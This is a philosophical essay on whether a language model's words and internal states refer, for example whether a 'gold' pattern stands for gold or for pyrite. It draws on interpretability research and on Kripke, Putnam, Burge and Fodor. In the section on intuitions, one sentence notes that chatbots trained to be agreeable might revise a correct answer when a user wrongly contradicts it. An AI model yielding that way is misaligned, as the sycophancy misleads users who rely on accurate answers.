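# What an AI system's concepts refer to, and whether idealised judgement can settle it

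## What it is for an AI system's concept to refer

A word or thought refers when it stands for something. The name "Paris" refers to a city, and a person's concept of gold refers to gold, so whether a thought containing that concept is true depends on facts about gold. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what makes words and thoughts refer to the things they do. The same question arises for the internal states of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These states formed while the network learned to predict text, and no programmer wrote them.

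Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a language model that appears on text about gold, such as passages on bullion prices, wedding rings or the California gold rush. They then give the model a passage that names no mineral but describes a brassy yellow lump that shatters under a hammer and leaves a greenish-black streak on a tile. The description fits pyrite, the iron mineral known as fool's gold, but the pattern still appears, and the model continues the passage with a gold strike. If the pattern stands for the chemical element, it is wrong here. If it stands for anything that looks like gold, it is accurate, and the error comes in a later step. If it stands only for the word "gold", it is a prediction about the coming text and can be right or wrong about that text, but not about the lump. Or the pattern may stand for nothing, and only the people studying it think of gold.

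The example is invented, but a real case resembles it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues examined Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading language model. They found an internal feature that became active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. Other bridges could also activate the feature. Chalmers counts this as a sign that the representation is fragile, but the label may instead be too narrow, and the feature may stand for a wider class of bridges. The feature's activity alone doesn't settle whether its response to other bridges is mistaken or correct.

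### Concepts, reference and content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, and so crucial to categorising, inferring, remembering and learning. What kind of thing they are is still disputed. Some philosophers mean by "concept" an abstract content that many thinkers can share. Cognitive scientists usually mean something physical, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* describes as a particular in the thinker's brain that refers to things in the world. The physical sense is the useful one for an AI system, where a concept is a reusable internal state or pattern that the system uses to think or compute about a thing or kind. For example, the system must be able to use the same pattern to think about selling gold and about melting it. To be a concept of gold, the pattern must also be about gold,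 which we can't simply assume.

Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or kind it stands for. Concepts, maps and pictures can refer as well as words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) notes. Philosophers widely presume that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold", refer. The extension of a concept is everything it applies to, so the extension of the concept of gold is all the gold there is, including gold nobody has dug up. The content of a state is what it represents, and it determines the conditions under which the state is true or accurate. Because of its content, the belief that a ring is gold is true if the ring is gold and false if it is plated brass.

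Metasemantics is the theory of what makes words or internal states have the content they have. In Chalmers's example, it is a semantic claim that "+" means addition, and a metasemantic claim that it does so because of how a community uses it. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who labels an internal pattern "gold" makes a semantic claim and relies, usually without stating it, on some metasemantic view about why the evidence supports that label.

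### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the network first maps each token to a list of numbers and then revises that list through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other tokens, so "gold" gets different numbers in "gold medal" and "gold mine". The list that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation vector, and a pattern like the one in the example is typically a direction in the space of these vectors. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

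Developers train the network on text, often trillions of words of it, by adjusting its numerical weights to improve its predictions. This stage, pretraining, yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. In post-training, they adjust the weights further to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using first examples of good responses to prompts and then responses that people have ranked. During pretraining on text, the network has no contact with gold. It receives only tokens that people produced, some of them in the presence of gold. Inferring from this that the network only predicts tokens would be a mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does.

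### Words, internal states and readers

People debating meaning in language models tend to conflate three questions: what the words in a model's output refer to, what its internal states represent, and what human readers take those words or states to mean.

Whether we can say what a model's words refer to without first saying what its internal states represent depends on our theory of meaning. The word "gold" in a printed encyclopedia refers to gold, although nothing inside the paper represents anything. Several philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey treat the output of language models similarly, as text that inherits its reference from human writing through causal chains. If they are right, a model can write true sentences about gold whatever its internal pattern represents, if anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues instead that this output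 has no meaning. It assumes that the meanings of expressions in a public language involve relations to extensions, and that the conventions of a linguistic community determine those meanings. Semantic internalists reject both assumptions. They hold that a word gets its meaning from the concept an individual associates with it, so what a model's words mean would depend on what its internal states represent.

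Readers are another source of error, because people supply a meaning for almost any fluent sentence, whatever produced it, and do the same for internal patterns when they give them English names. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, but Chalmers notes that Claude itself did the interpreting, which he finds "somewhat questionable".

### Information and use

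Most theories of what determines the content of an internal state rest on one or both of two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. On an information principle, a state represents what it carries information about, so its content depends on what causes it. On a use principle, content depends on a state's effects, so a state represents gold, roughly, when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at gold.

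Chalmers's earlier lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives crude one-line versions of the main families of theory, using a mental symbol CAT, which I replace here with GOLD. On causal and informational theories, GOLD refers to gold if gold typically causes GOLD to occur, or if the two reliably go together. On teleological theories (teleosemantics), GOLD refers to gold if gold produces it when the system is doing what selection or learning shaped it to do. Both families explain reference in terms of information. On interpretivist theories, GOLD refers to gold if reading it that way makes the best sense of the system's actions. On inferential or conceptual-role theories, its reference depends on the pattern of inferences around the symbol, such as the step from "this is gold" to "this is a metal", or from "this shatters under a hammer" to "this is not gold". These last two families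 explain reference in terms of use. Phenomenal theories ground content in conscious experience, so they fit neither group and offer little help with a system whose consciousness is itself in doubt.

Simple causal theories have trouble explaining mistakes. Millière and Buckner use a standard philosophical example, a frog with a neural state that flies cause and bees sometimes cause too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. By the same reasoning, the model's pattern in the earlier example would represent gold-or-pyrite, and the model could not mistake one for the other. A workable theory has to specify which causes determine what a state represents, and most naturalistic theories do this by appealing to the state's function, meaning what it is supposed to respond to.

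With a language model, it is also hard to tell from a pattern's causes whether it refers to a thing or to the word for it. Gold affects miners, jewellers and chemists, they write sentences, and the sentences become the tokens that produce the pattern. The pattern carries information about every link in that chain, so an information principle by itself does not pick out the metal over the word. The model's outputs are limited evidence too, because a pure language model mainly produces text, and writing aimed at gold is hard to tell from writing aimed at the word "gold". Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether such a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks these models can at least represent the structure of the non-linguistic world. A model that controlled a purchasing account, and could send back a bad delivery, would give an interpreter more evidence.

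Few philosophers now expect either information or use alone to determine what every concept refers to. Information works well for perception but badly for concepts such as addition or democracy, which do not cause things in the way that a red square does. Use suits abstract concepts better but often leaves several assignments of content equally good. These problems have led to recent interest in two-tiered theories, which fix the content of a few basic concepts in one way and build the rest on them in another. Karen Neander gave a teleological account of perceptual representation only. Robbie Williams added an interpretivist upper tier to it, and Chalmers favours an inferential one. All of these accounts start from something like perception, which has no obvious counterpart in a model trained on text alone. Millière and Buckner raise a similar worry about conceptual role, because Ned Block's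 original version required the role to run from sensory inputs to behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense.

### Why the content of goals and beliefs matters

Chalmers discusses a practical side of this question under the name "propositional interpretability". Conceptual interpretability aims to find the concepts a system is using, while propositional interpretability aims to find its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire or subjective probability, towards something that can be true or false, for instance that the vault holds gold. A list of active concepts is not enough to identify these attitudes, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition doesn't settle the attitude, since one system may believe that members of some group are often denied loans,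 while another may have this as a goal.

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term challenge. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system, together with relevant facts about its environment, and return a running list of its attitudes. His toy log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. The idea descends from a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, but it comes closer to being one with an artificial network, because researchers can inspect nearly every number in the network.

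Such a log is only as useful as its account of what the system's concepts refer to. For example, it might contain the entry "Goal: fill the vault with gold". If GOLD refers to the element, a vault full of pyrite is a failure, and a competent system will test what it buys. If GOLD refers to anything that looks like gold, the pyrite fully achieves the goal, but someone reading the entry in ordinary English would not realise this.

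Language models may not have beliefs or goals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the question into whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act, and find the case for representations stronger. Chalmers avoids the dispute with a looser notion of generalised attitudes, on which even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. But the problem of reference remains, because we still need to explain why the thermostat's state represents the temperature of the room and not that of its own sensor.

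### Kinds of evidence, and why they conflict

Experimenters can test the two principles separately. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activation vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors carry information about that property. An intervention deliberately changes the activations to test whether the model uses that information. Millière and Buckner's example is grammatical number. A probe can show that a model's activations encode that "keys" is plural in "The keys to the cabinet". In a 2022 study, Lasri and colleagues erased such information from a model's activations, which impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects.

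What activates a representation and what it does to the output do not always suggest the same concept. Much current work uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activation vectors as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, observe that a feature with a clear description of when it activates may have weak or unexpected effects on the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tokens that activate a feature from those it makes more likely. For example, a feature could activate on the word "gold" and mainly make "medal" more likely. Its causes would suggest that it is a gold feature, but its effects would suggest this much less clearly.

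Agreement between the two tests would not settle the question either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that different networks can have internal states with a similar geometry while responding to different properties of their inputs. A mapping from states to the world therefore does not show that the states represent it. Millière and Buckner add that a pattern can pass both tests and still be only a step in a causal process. To count as a representation, it must also be capable of being wrong, and we need a theory of content to determine when it is.

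Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would base interpretation on what systems do, because they consider methods that read internal states too fragile. An experimenter could describe many lumps of gold and pyrite and record how a model sorts them, though the model may sort them correctly because its training text contained the same descriptions. The experimenter could also ask the model for a definition, or for its verdict on a case described in full detail. Thought experiments and formal proofs bear on which facts could fix reference, but they don't measure any particular model.

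A probe might read GOLD on the pyrite passage while the same model, asked to sort the lump, answers "pyrite" and defines gold as the element with atomic number 79. Part of this conflict may be measurement error. But part may remain however much the instruments improve, because a philosopher who puts information first and one who puts use first will weigh the same results differently, and no further probe can settle which of them is right. Externalists, who hold that content depends partly on facts outside the system, would deny that any inspection of the network could be enough to settle what its concepts refer to. On their view, two models with identical weights might differ in what their gold patterns stand for if the people who wrote one model's training text had lived among gold and the people who wrote the other's had lived among something else that resembled it.

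## Thought experiments about causal history

The idea that two identical systems can refer to different things comes from thought experiments about people. Philosophers devised the best-known ones in the 1970s to argue against the view that a speaker's own knowledge determines what their words refer to.

### Gödel, Twin Earth and arthritis

Descriptivism, which Saul Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that speakers associate a name with a description, and that the name refers to whatever uniquely fits it. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagined a speaker whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. He then supposed that a man called Schmidt had really done the work, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt fits the description, so descriptivism implies that the speaker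 has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, and that the speaker has been talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him.

Kripke instead pictured names passing from person to person. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads. Someone far down the chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Koch divides this picture into two parts. First, something must fix the name's reference, either a naming ceremony with the bearer present or a stipulation that the name applies to whatever fits some description. New speakers then borrow the reference by hearing the name from someone already in the chain and intending to use it as that person did. The intention matters because people can reuse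 a name for something else. In Kripke's example, if I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, I start a new chain.

Kripke gave a similar account of words for kinds, and fool's gold was one of his examples. Pyrite has the appearance people first used to identify gold, but it isn't gold, because it is a different substance from the samples they called "gold".

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H2O. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earthling at that time and his double on Twin Earth have the same experiences and associate the same descriptions with "water", yet the Earthling's word refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Putnam also described a division of linguistic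 labour. Most people who wear gold can't reliably tell it from imitations, but their word "gold" still refers to gold because their community includes experts who can.

Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), kept the physical surroundings fixed and changed only the community. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where everyone also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. His belief is true in that community, but it is not about arthritis. Burge concluded that a community's usage affects what a person thinks as well as what their words mean. This matters for AI systems because a pattern inside a network is more like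 a thought than a word.

The speakers in these cases lack identifying knowledge, but each has more than a history of use. Kripke's speaker intends the name to refer to the same thing as it does for the people he learned it from. Putnam's Earthling has drunk the local liquid and uses "water" for whatever is the same stuff as that. Burge's patient wants to use the word correctly and treats the doctor's correction as settling the matter. The cases are therefore good evidence that reference doesn't require identifying knowledge, but they don't show that a history of use is enough by itself.

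### Inherited reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words of language models refer because of where those words come from. Baggio and Murphy summarise this argument, then criticise it, in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The argument compares two inscriptions of one sentence. In the first, a friend called Luke sends a text message saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. This is false, since Gödel proved it. But Luke's claim is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, so his "Peano" refers to Peano. In the second, ants happen to wear a path in the sand that spells the same sentence. The path isn't about anybody, because it has no history in which people used the name for Peano. A model's training text has that history, so on this argument the model's "Peano" refers to Peano, however little the model gets right about him.

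Koch reaches the same conclusion through a longer argument. He assumes that language models have no mental states, and so no intentions, which makes the conclusion harder to establish. He asks only what the words refer to, not what a model might mean by them. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A name refers to whatever stands at the origin of the chain of use to which it belongs.
2. A user joins the chain if something ensures that the user will go on using the name as earlier users did. In people, an intention ensures this.
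3. From then on, the name keeps its reference unless the user forms an intention to use it differently.
4. The texts on which developers train a model come from people whose names belong to such chains.
5. The design of the model ensures that it uses names as those texts use them.
6. A system without intentions can't form an intention to use a name differently.

Names in a model's output therefore refer to the same things as our names do. Koch extends this conclusion to words for kinds, which would include "gold". If he is right, what the model wrote about a gold strike in the pyrite example was false, whatever its internal pattern stands for.

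Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the correspondents. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything on land.

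Koch replies that reference doesn't require passing the test that the octopus fails. His example is Martha, who has lived for years in isolation on a Pacific island and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama wasn't born in the United States. Martha couldn't pick Obama out of a crowd, and the only thing she has heard about him is false. But when she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama. Similarly, the octopus's word "bear" might refer to bears even though the octopus doesn't know what a bear is. This wouldn't refute Bender and Koller's point about understanding.

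Martha's case differs somewhat from the octopus's, though, because she is ignorant about only one man and knows what people, births and countries are. The octopus is in her position with every word. Kripke's cases always involve a speaker who understands one name badly and many other words well, so they don't test whether someone could borrow an entire language. Models that also take images, such as the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, are somewhat less like the octopus, but most of their words still come only from text.

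### Must the borrower intend to borrow?

Kripke wrote that the person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye use this requirement against the inheritance argument. They support the requirement with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and announces that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see that, so they naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", even though a more natural interpretation would have made her right. They argue more generally that any string of sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages, and that a speaker's intentions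 are needed to connect it with the conventions of one of them. Someone who says there is something in the boot may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on which English she is speaking.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection and answered that the intention would have to be very slight, something like a general, unarticulated intention to take part in a linguistic community. They saw no clear argument that language models can have such an intention, or that they can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the relevant intentions can be implicit. On their account, Sita has such an intention because she has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and one of these concepts explains why she said what she said. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the surrounding text is about.

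That is true only of the model's first step. Because of attention, later layers compute different activation vectors for "bat" in a passage on cricket and a passage on caves, and those differences affect the words that follow. Such vectors could play the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply with their more general claim that a set of vectors is open to many interpretations and so doesn't represent either kind of bat. But that is a problem about how any internal state gets its content, and a similar problem arises for neurons.

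Koch himself avoids the requirement by asking what the intention is for. He points out that people use names more or less automatically, so they can't need to form an intention with every use, and that an intention to refer to one particular person would require knowledge that Kripke showed speakers don't need. Kripke needed a way to exclude the aardvark, which an intention provides in people and training provides in a model. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch has overlooked a better option, an implicit intention to use the name as others do. If a woman mentioned Obama several times and then told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him, even though she had no contrary intention.

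Green also attacks the premise about design, Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. People learn words by seeing beach balls and calling them red, and they use words to apologise and to warn. Koch himself hesitates to say that a model apologises or warns. This shows that Koch overstated the premise, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because a chain requires only that reference stays the same. Martha does far less with "Obama" than his family do, but she still refers to him.

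Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that copying can pass on reference even when nobody intends it to. If a page of a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference, and use very simple models to extend it from copies to new sentences. A program that picks single words at random from its training text copies words that refer, but if those words happen to form a sentence, the sentence has no meaning, like letters blown into sand by the wind. A program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data can output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful. This sentence has meaning because the second program reliably preserves the form of the original. They suggest that a language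 model reliably preserves something richer, which they call intelligibility: someone could understand the text according to the conventions of the language.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the text had the same statistics, training would have produced the same weights and the same outputs. An externalist can accept every step of this. Putnam's two speakers are also alike on the inside, yet their words differ in reference because their causal histories differ. The example shows that a model couldn't detect which language it had learned, but borrowing a name doesn't require being able to detect its referent.

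The photocopier comparison is also imperfect because each word on the copy comes from exactly one original word, while a model's "Aristotle" comes from thousands of passages, some about the philosopher and others about the shipping magnate. Green accepts that the name is then ambiguous. Mention of the four causes or Jackie Onassis will usually settle which man the name refers to, and where nothing settles it there may be no fact of the matter, as sometimes happens when people use a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is never a fact of the matter. Even when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, they hold that "bat" has no meaning there, and that readers supply an "ersatz" one by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer. Sita's case gives some support to the idea that intentions can override context, but much less to the idea that context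 can't settle anything when there is no intention.

### Grammar, designers and readers

Green would prefer to do without chains altogether. He borrows J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, with sensitivity to their grammar. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar but not what "Mbwa anabweka" means can still utter it, and the sentence will mean that the dog barks. Dust that settles into the same letters contains no words at all. Models clearly respond to grammar, so on Green's view their outputs are real words with their ordinary meanings, including words such as "every" and "must" that nobody introduced in a naming ceremony. But English* has the same grammar as English, so sensitivity to grammar can't explain why a model's "gold" has its English meaning rather than its English* meaning. Green's argument therefore also seems to depend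 on where the model got its words.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the history matters in a different way. He denies that a model joins any chain, because training uses posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring what the books claim. He argues that the outputs have meaning because the designers intended the system to produce true answers. For example, Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends each of them messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although no employee has either in mind, because the bank and its customers set up an arrangement for that purpose. A thermostat's display can be true for similar reasons. On this account, a duplicate of a language model that came into being by accident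 would state no truths.

Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak support because, by its own account, it was repeating public documentation. His proposal also depends heavily on the history that he plays down. Designers intend "gold" in the output to mean what it means in English, which depends on how English speakers have used the word. His suggestion that a model handles names roughly as descriptions raises another problem. If its names got their reference that way, its "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt in Kripke's story, so the designers' intentions would have to overrule the descriptions.

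Baggio and Murphy reject the assumption behind all these proposals, that words refer. They argue that people refer, using mental models and a language faculty. Luke's message and the ants' path give a reader the same marks. The difference is in the reader, who suspects an intention behind one and not the other. Baggio and Murphy also draw on meta-internalism, the view that even if a name's reference depends on outside facts, the speaker's own mental states determine that those facts count. A related view, causal descriptivism, makes the causal chain part of the description that the speaker associates with the name.

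Baggio and Murphy also object that the inheritance argument doesn't cover all words. Externalists favour names and words for natural kinds, but "democracy" and "love" have histories that don't lead back to any object, and "here" in a model's output has no obvious place to pick out. This objection limits the argument's scope but doesn't affect how it applies to "gold" or "Peano". The argument about readers is less convincing, because a reader can be wrong about whether there was an intention, and then something other than the reader's state must make the reader wrong. Baggio and Murphy themselves want to call a model's sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" false, and not merely false on somebody's interpretation. They suggest that model outputs can be *about* electrons, for example, without referring to them, but it is unclear how a sentence about electrons could be false if nothing in it stood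 for electrons.

### Names that a model coins

Inheritance cannot explain how new words refer, even if it works for old ones. Lederman and Mahowald point out that language models can invent a name and apparently use it to refer to something that did not exist before. Suppose a model writes a short program that screens mineral descriptions for pyrite, calls it Pyrolix, and later warns that Pyrolix fails on wet samples. The warning seems to be about that program, and to be true or false depending on how the program runs. But nobody in the training data used "Pyrolix" for this program, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier use.

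Names that a language model coins are a problem for what Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, the idea that these models are like libraries or printing presses, which pass on meaning but have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. The simplest explanation of a coined name is that the model intended to name something. Interpretationists can accept this explanation, because they hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and they do not require the system to be conscious. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, coined names are evidence that models have intentions.

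A defender of the library view could say that a description fixes the name's reference, as Kripke allowed, and that the words "the program above" inherit their meanings in the usual way. Koch thinks it plausible that a model could introduce a name like this and let users pick it up. But fixing reference by description is a stipulation, and a stipulation looks very much like an intention. The defender could instead say that the user who adopts the name gives it its reference. That works in conversation, but it is less plausible when the name goes into a file from which another program retrieves the right code and no person ever reads it. Wheeler could still appeal to whoever set up the arrangement, as with the bank's messages.

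### Externalism without the human parts

Much of this dispute is about whether models have something that people have. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think this is the wrong question. They argue that existing externalist theories describe how humans happen to be connected to the world. Intentions and naming ceremonies are details of the human case, and a theory for AI systems should abstract from them and keep the external relations that determine reference.

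Cappelen and Dever's main example is a credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit outputs 550, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what makes 550 a judgement of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and some 150,000 weighted connections, and how the numbers for her case pass through them, but this doesn't answer her question. With other training data, the same starting network could have learned to guess people's political affiliation. It became a credit scorer because its designers gave it millions of old applications and repeatedly adjusted its weights to bring its outputs closer to the scores that human assessors had assigned. Cappelen and Dever propose that this history plays the part that naming and transmission play for human words.

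For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from Gareth Evans, who was worried about unintended changes of reference. "Madagascar" once applied to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo, who meant to use the name as others did, applied it to the island. Kripke's causal chain seems to lead back to the mainland. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, which is now the island. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model starts with a single vector for the name "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is its dominant source, a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They add that everything has causes, but most effects don't represent their causes.

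Once the human-specific details are removed from a theory of content, there are many ways to fill it in. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing by the interpreter's knowledge, which means favouring theories on which people can learn the most from what AI systems produce. SmartCredit's training compared its outputs with assessors' scores, not with whether borrowers repaid. Its output of 550 for Lucie might mean that she is a bad risk, or that an assessor would have given her a low score. The causal history includes both credit risk and assessors' scoring, so the criterion has to decide between the two readings.

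Both readings may be wrong. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that sophisticated AI systems plausibly have contents that people do not or cannot express. SmartCredit's inputs include bank balances, "likes" and the accounts that applicants follow on social media, and some combination of these might predict assessors' scores without matching any category we have a word for. The pattern that appears on passages about both gold and pyrite could also lack a matching English word, and "gold" would then be only the nearest label. A guide that favours what human interpreters can learn could mislead us in such cases, because it gives us a reason to prefer contents that we can express.

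### Intuitions about unfamiliar speakers

Intuitions about cases work best as counterexamples. If Kripke's speaker refers to Gödel without being able to identify him, then any theory that requires every speaker to have identifying knowledge is wrong, whatever is true of language models. It is harder to extend the verdict to language models themselves, because the original cases change one thing about an ordinary person, whereas a model differs from that person in perception, memory, training and perhaps in having no intentions at all. The comparisons philosophers use to fill this gap support different answers, because a model resembles the photocopier in its sources, the octopus in its isolation and Luke in its fluency. Someone who finds it obvious that a model's "Peano" refers, or that it doesn't, has probably already decided which of these resemblances matters. Justifying that decision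 requires a theory of what reference depends on, which the intuition can't provide.

We can also learn more from the cases about a model's words than about its internal states. Burge extended his conclusion to thoughts, but his patient accepts the doctor's correction. A chatbot will usually revise its answer when a user tells it that the lump is pyrite, but developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and it might revise just as readily if the user were wrong. So its word "gold" may refer to the element by inheritance while the internal pattern behind the word stands for anything brassy and yellow, and the word's history doesn't settle what the pattern stands for.

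## Arguments from function and training

The simplest theory of what an internal pattern represents is that it represents whatever typically causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with tree rings. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean twelve years of growth, without anyone having to agree on that meaning. Smoke means fire in the same way, but only if there really is a fire. A thought that there is a fire can be false, so a causal theory of thought has to explain how a state can be wrong.

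### The problem of error

Suppose a training corpus contains 10,000 passages about gold and 500 about pyrite. The GOLD pattern from the earlier example is active on 9,500 of the gold passages, on 100 of the pyrite passages and on nothing else. We can score a candidate content in two ways, by how many of the activations fit it and by how many of its instances activate the pattern.

| Candidate content | Activations that fit it | Instances that activate GOLD |
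|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9,500 of 9,600 (99.0%) | 9,500 of 10,000 (95.0%) |
| Gold or pyrite | 9,600 of 9,600 (100%) | 9,600 of 10,500 (91.4%) |
| Whatever activates GOLD | 9,600 of 9,600 (100%) | 9,600 of 9,600 (100%) |

If "typically" means more than 90 per cent on both counts, "gold" and "gold or pyrite" both pass. If it means the best fit to the activations, "gold or pyrite" scores higher than "gold", because widening a category can never lower that score. Counting coverage as well helps "gold" against "gold or pyrite", but the third candidate then outscores both, with a perfect score. If that candidate is correct, the pattern never makes an error, even when it responds to pyrite or fails to respond to 500 passages about gold. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

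An obvious repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. A fox in thick fog may make someone think of a dog, but fog is abnormal, so foxes aren't part of the thought's content. A truncated or garbled passage might be abnormal in the same way, but the pyrite passage is clear. To exclude it, we would have to define normal conditions as those in which the pattern responds only to gold, which assumes the content the theory was supposed to explain.

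Requiring normal conditions also doesn't rule out the intermediate steps between a thing and the state it causes. Even in good light, a dog causes a thought only by way of an image on the retina, and the theory must explain why the thought isn't about the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case in which no dog is present: someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. This is an odd case for people, but a text-only model is always in this position. The question "Which metal has the symbol Au?" will activate GOLD even if there is no gold nearby.

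### Dretske's and Fodor's repairs

Fred Dretske answered this problem in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) by separating learning from later use. While a child is learning, a teacher makes sure that only dogs produce the state, and this fixes its content. If a fox produces the state years later, the child has made a mistake. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning. He also pointed out that a fox would have produced the state during the lessons if one had appeared, so the child may have learned a response to both dogs and foxes.

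The complaint about timing applies less to neural networks, because their weights stop changing when training stops. But developers don't keep misleading cases out of the training text. In the numerical example, GOLD responded to pyrite during training, so Dretske's rule would include pyrite in GOLD's content.

Fodor's own proposal, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, relies on what would happen if the causal links were different. Foxes cause DOG only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing DOG, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped causing it, dogs would still cause it. On this account, DOG means dog because the link from foxes depends on the link from dogs and not the other way round.

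It isn't clear that the links in a network have the structure Fodor's test requires. GOLD might respond to most gold passages because of words such as "bullion" and "carat", and to the pyrite passages because of "brassy" and "yellow". Further training could then remove either response and leave the other, and if neither depends on the other, Fodor's test doesn't exclude pyrite. The intermediate steps cause more trouble, because gold affects GOLD only through text. If the text stopped activating GOLD, gold would no longer influence it, but the text would still activate GOLD if gold disappeared tomorrow. The link from gold therefore depends on the link from text, but not the reverse, so Fodor's test seems to imply that GOLD represents text. Fodor discussed the corresponding problem about images on the retina, but a reply that works for an animal with several senses and a movable body may not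 work for a system whose only input is text.

### What a state is supposed to do

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske changed his approach, arguing that a state comes to represent something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. This makes content depend on function, which is the central idea of teleosemantics.

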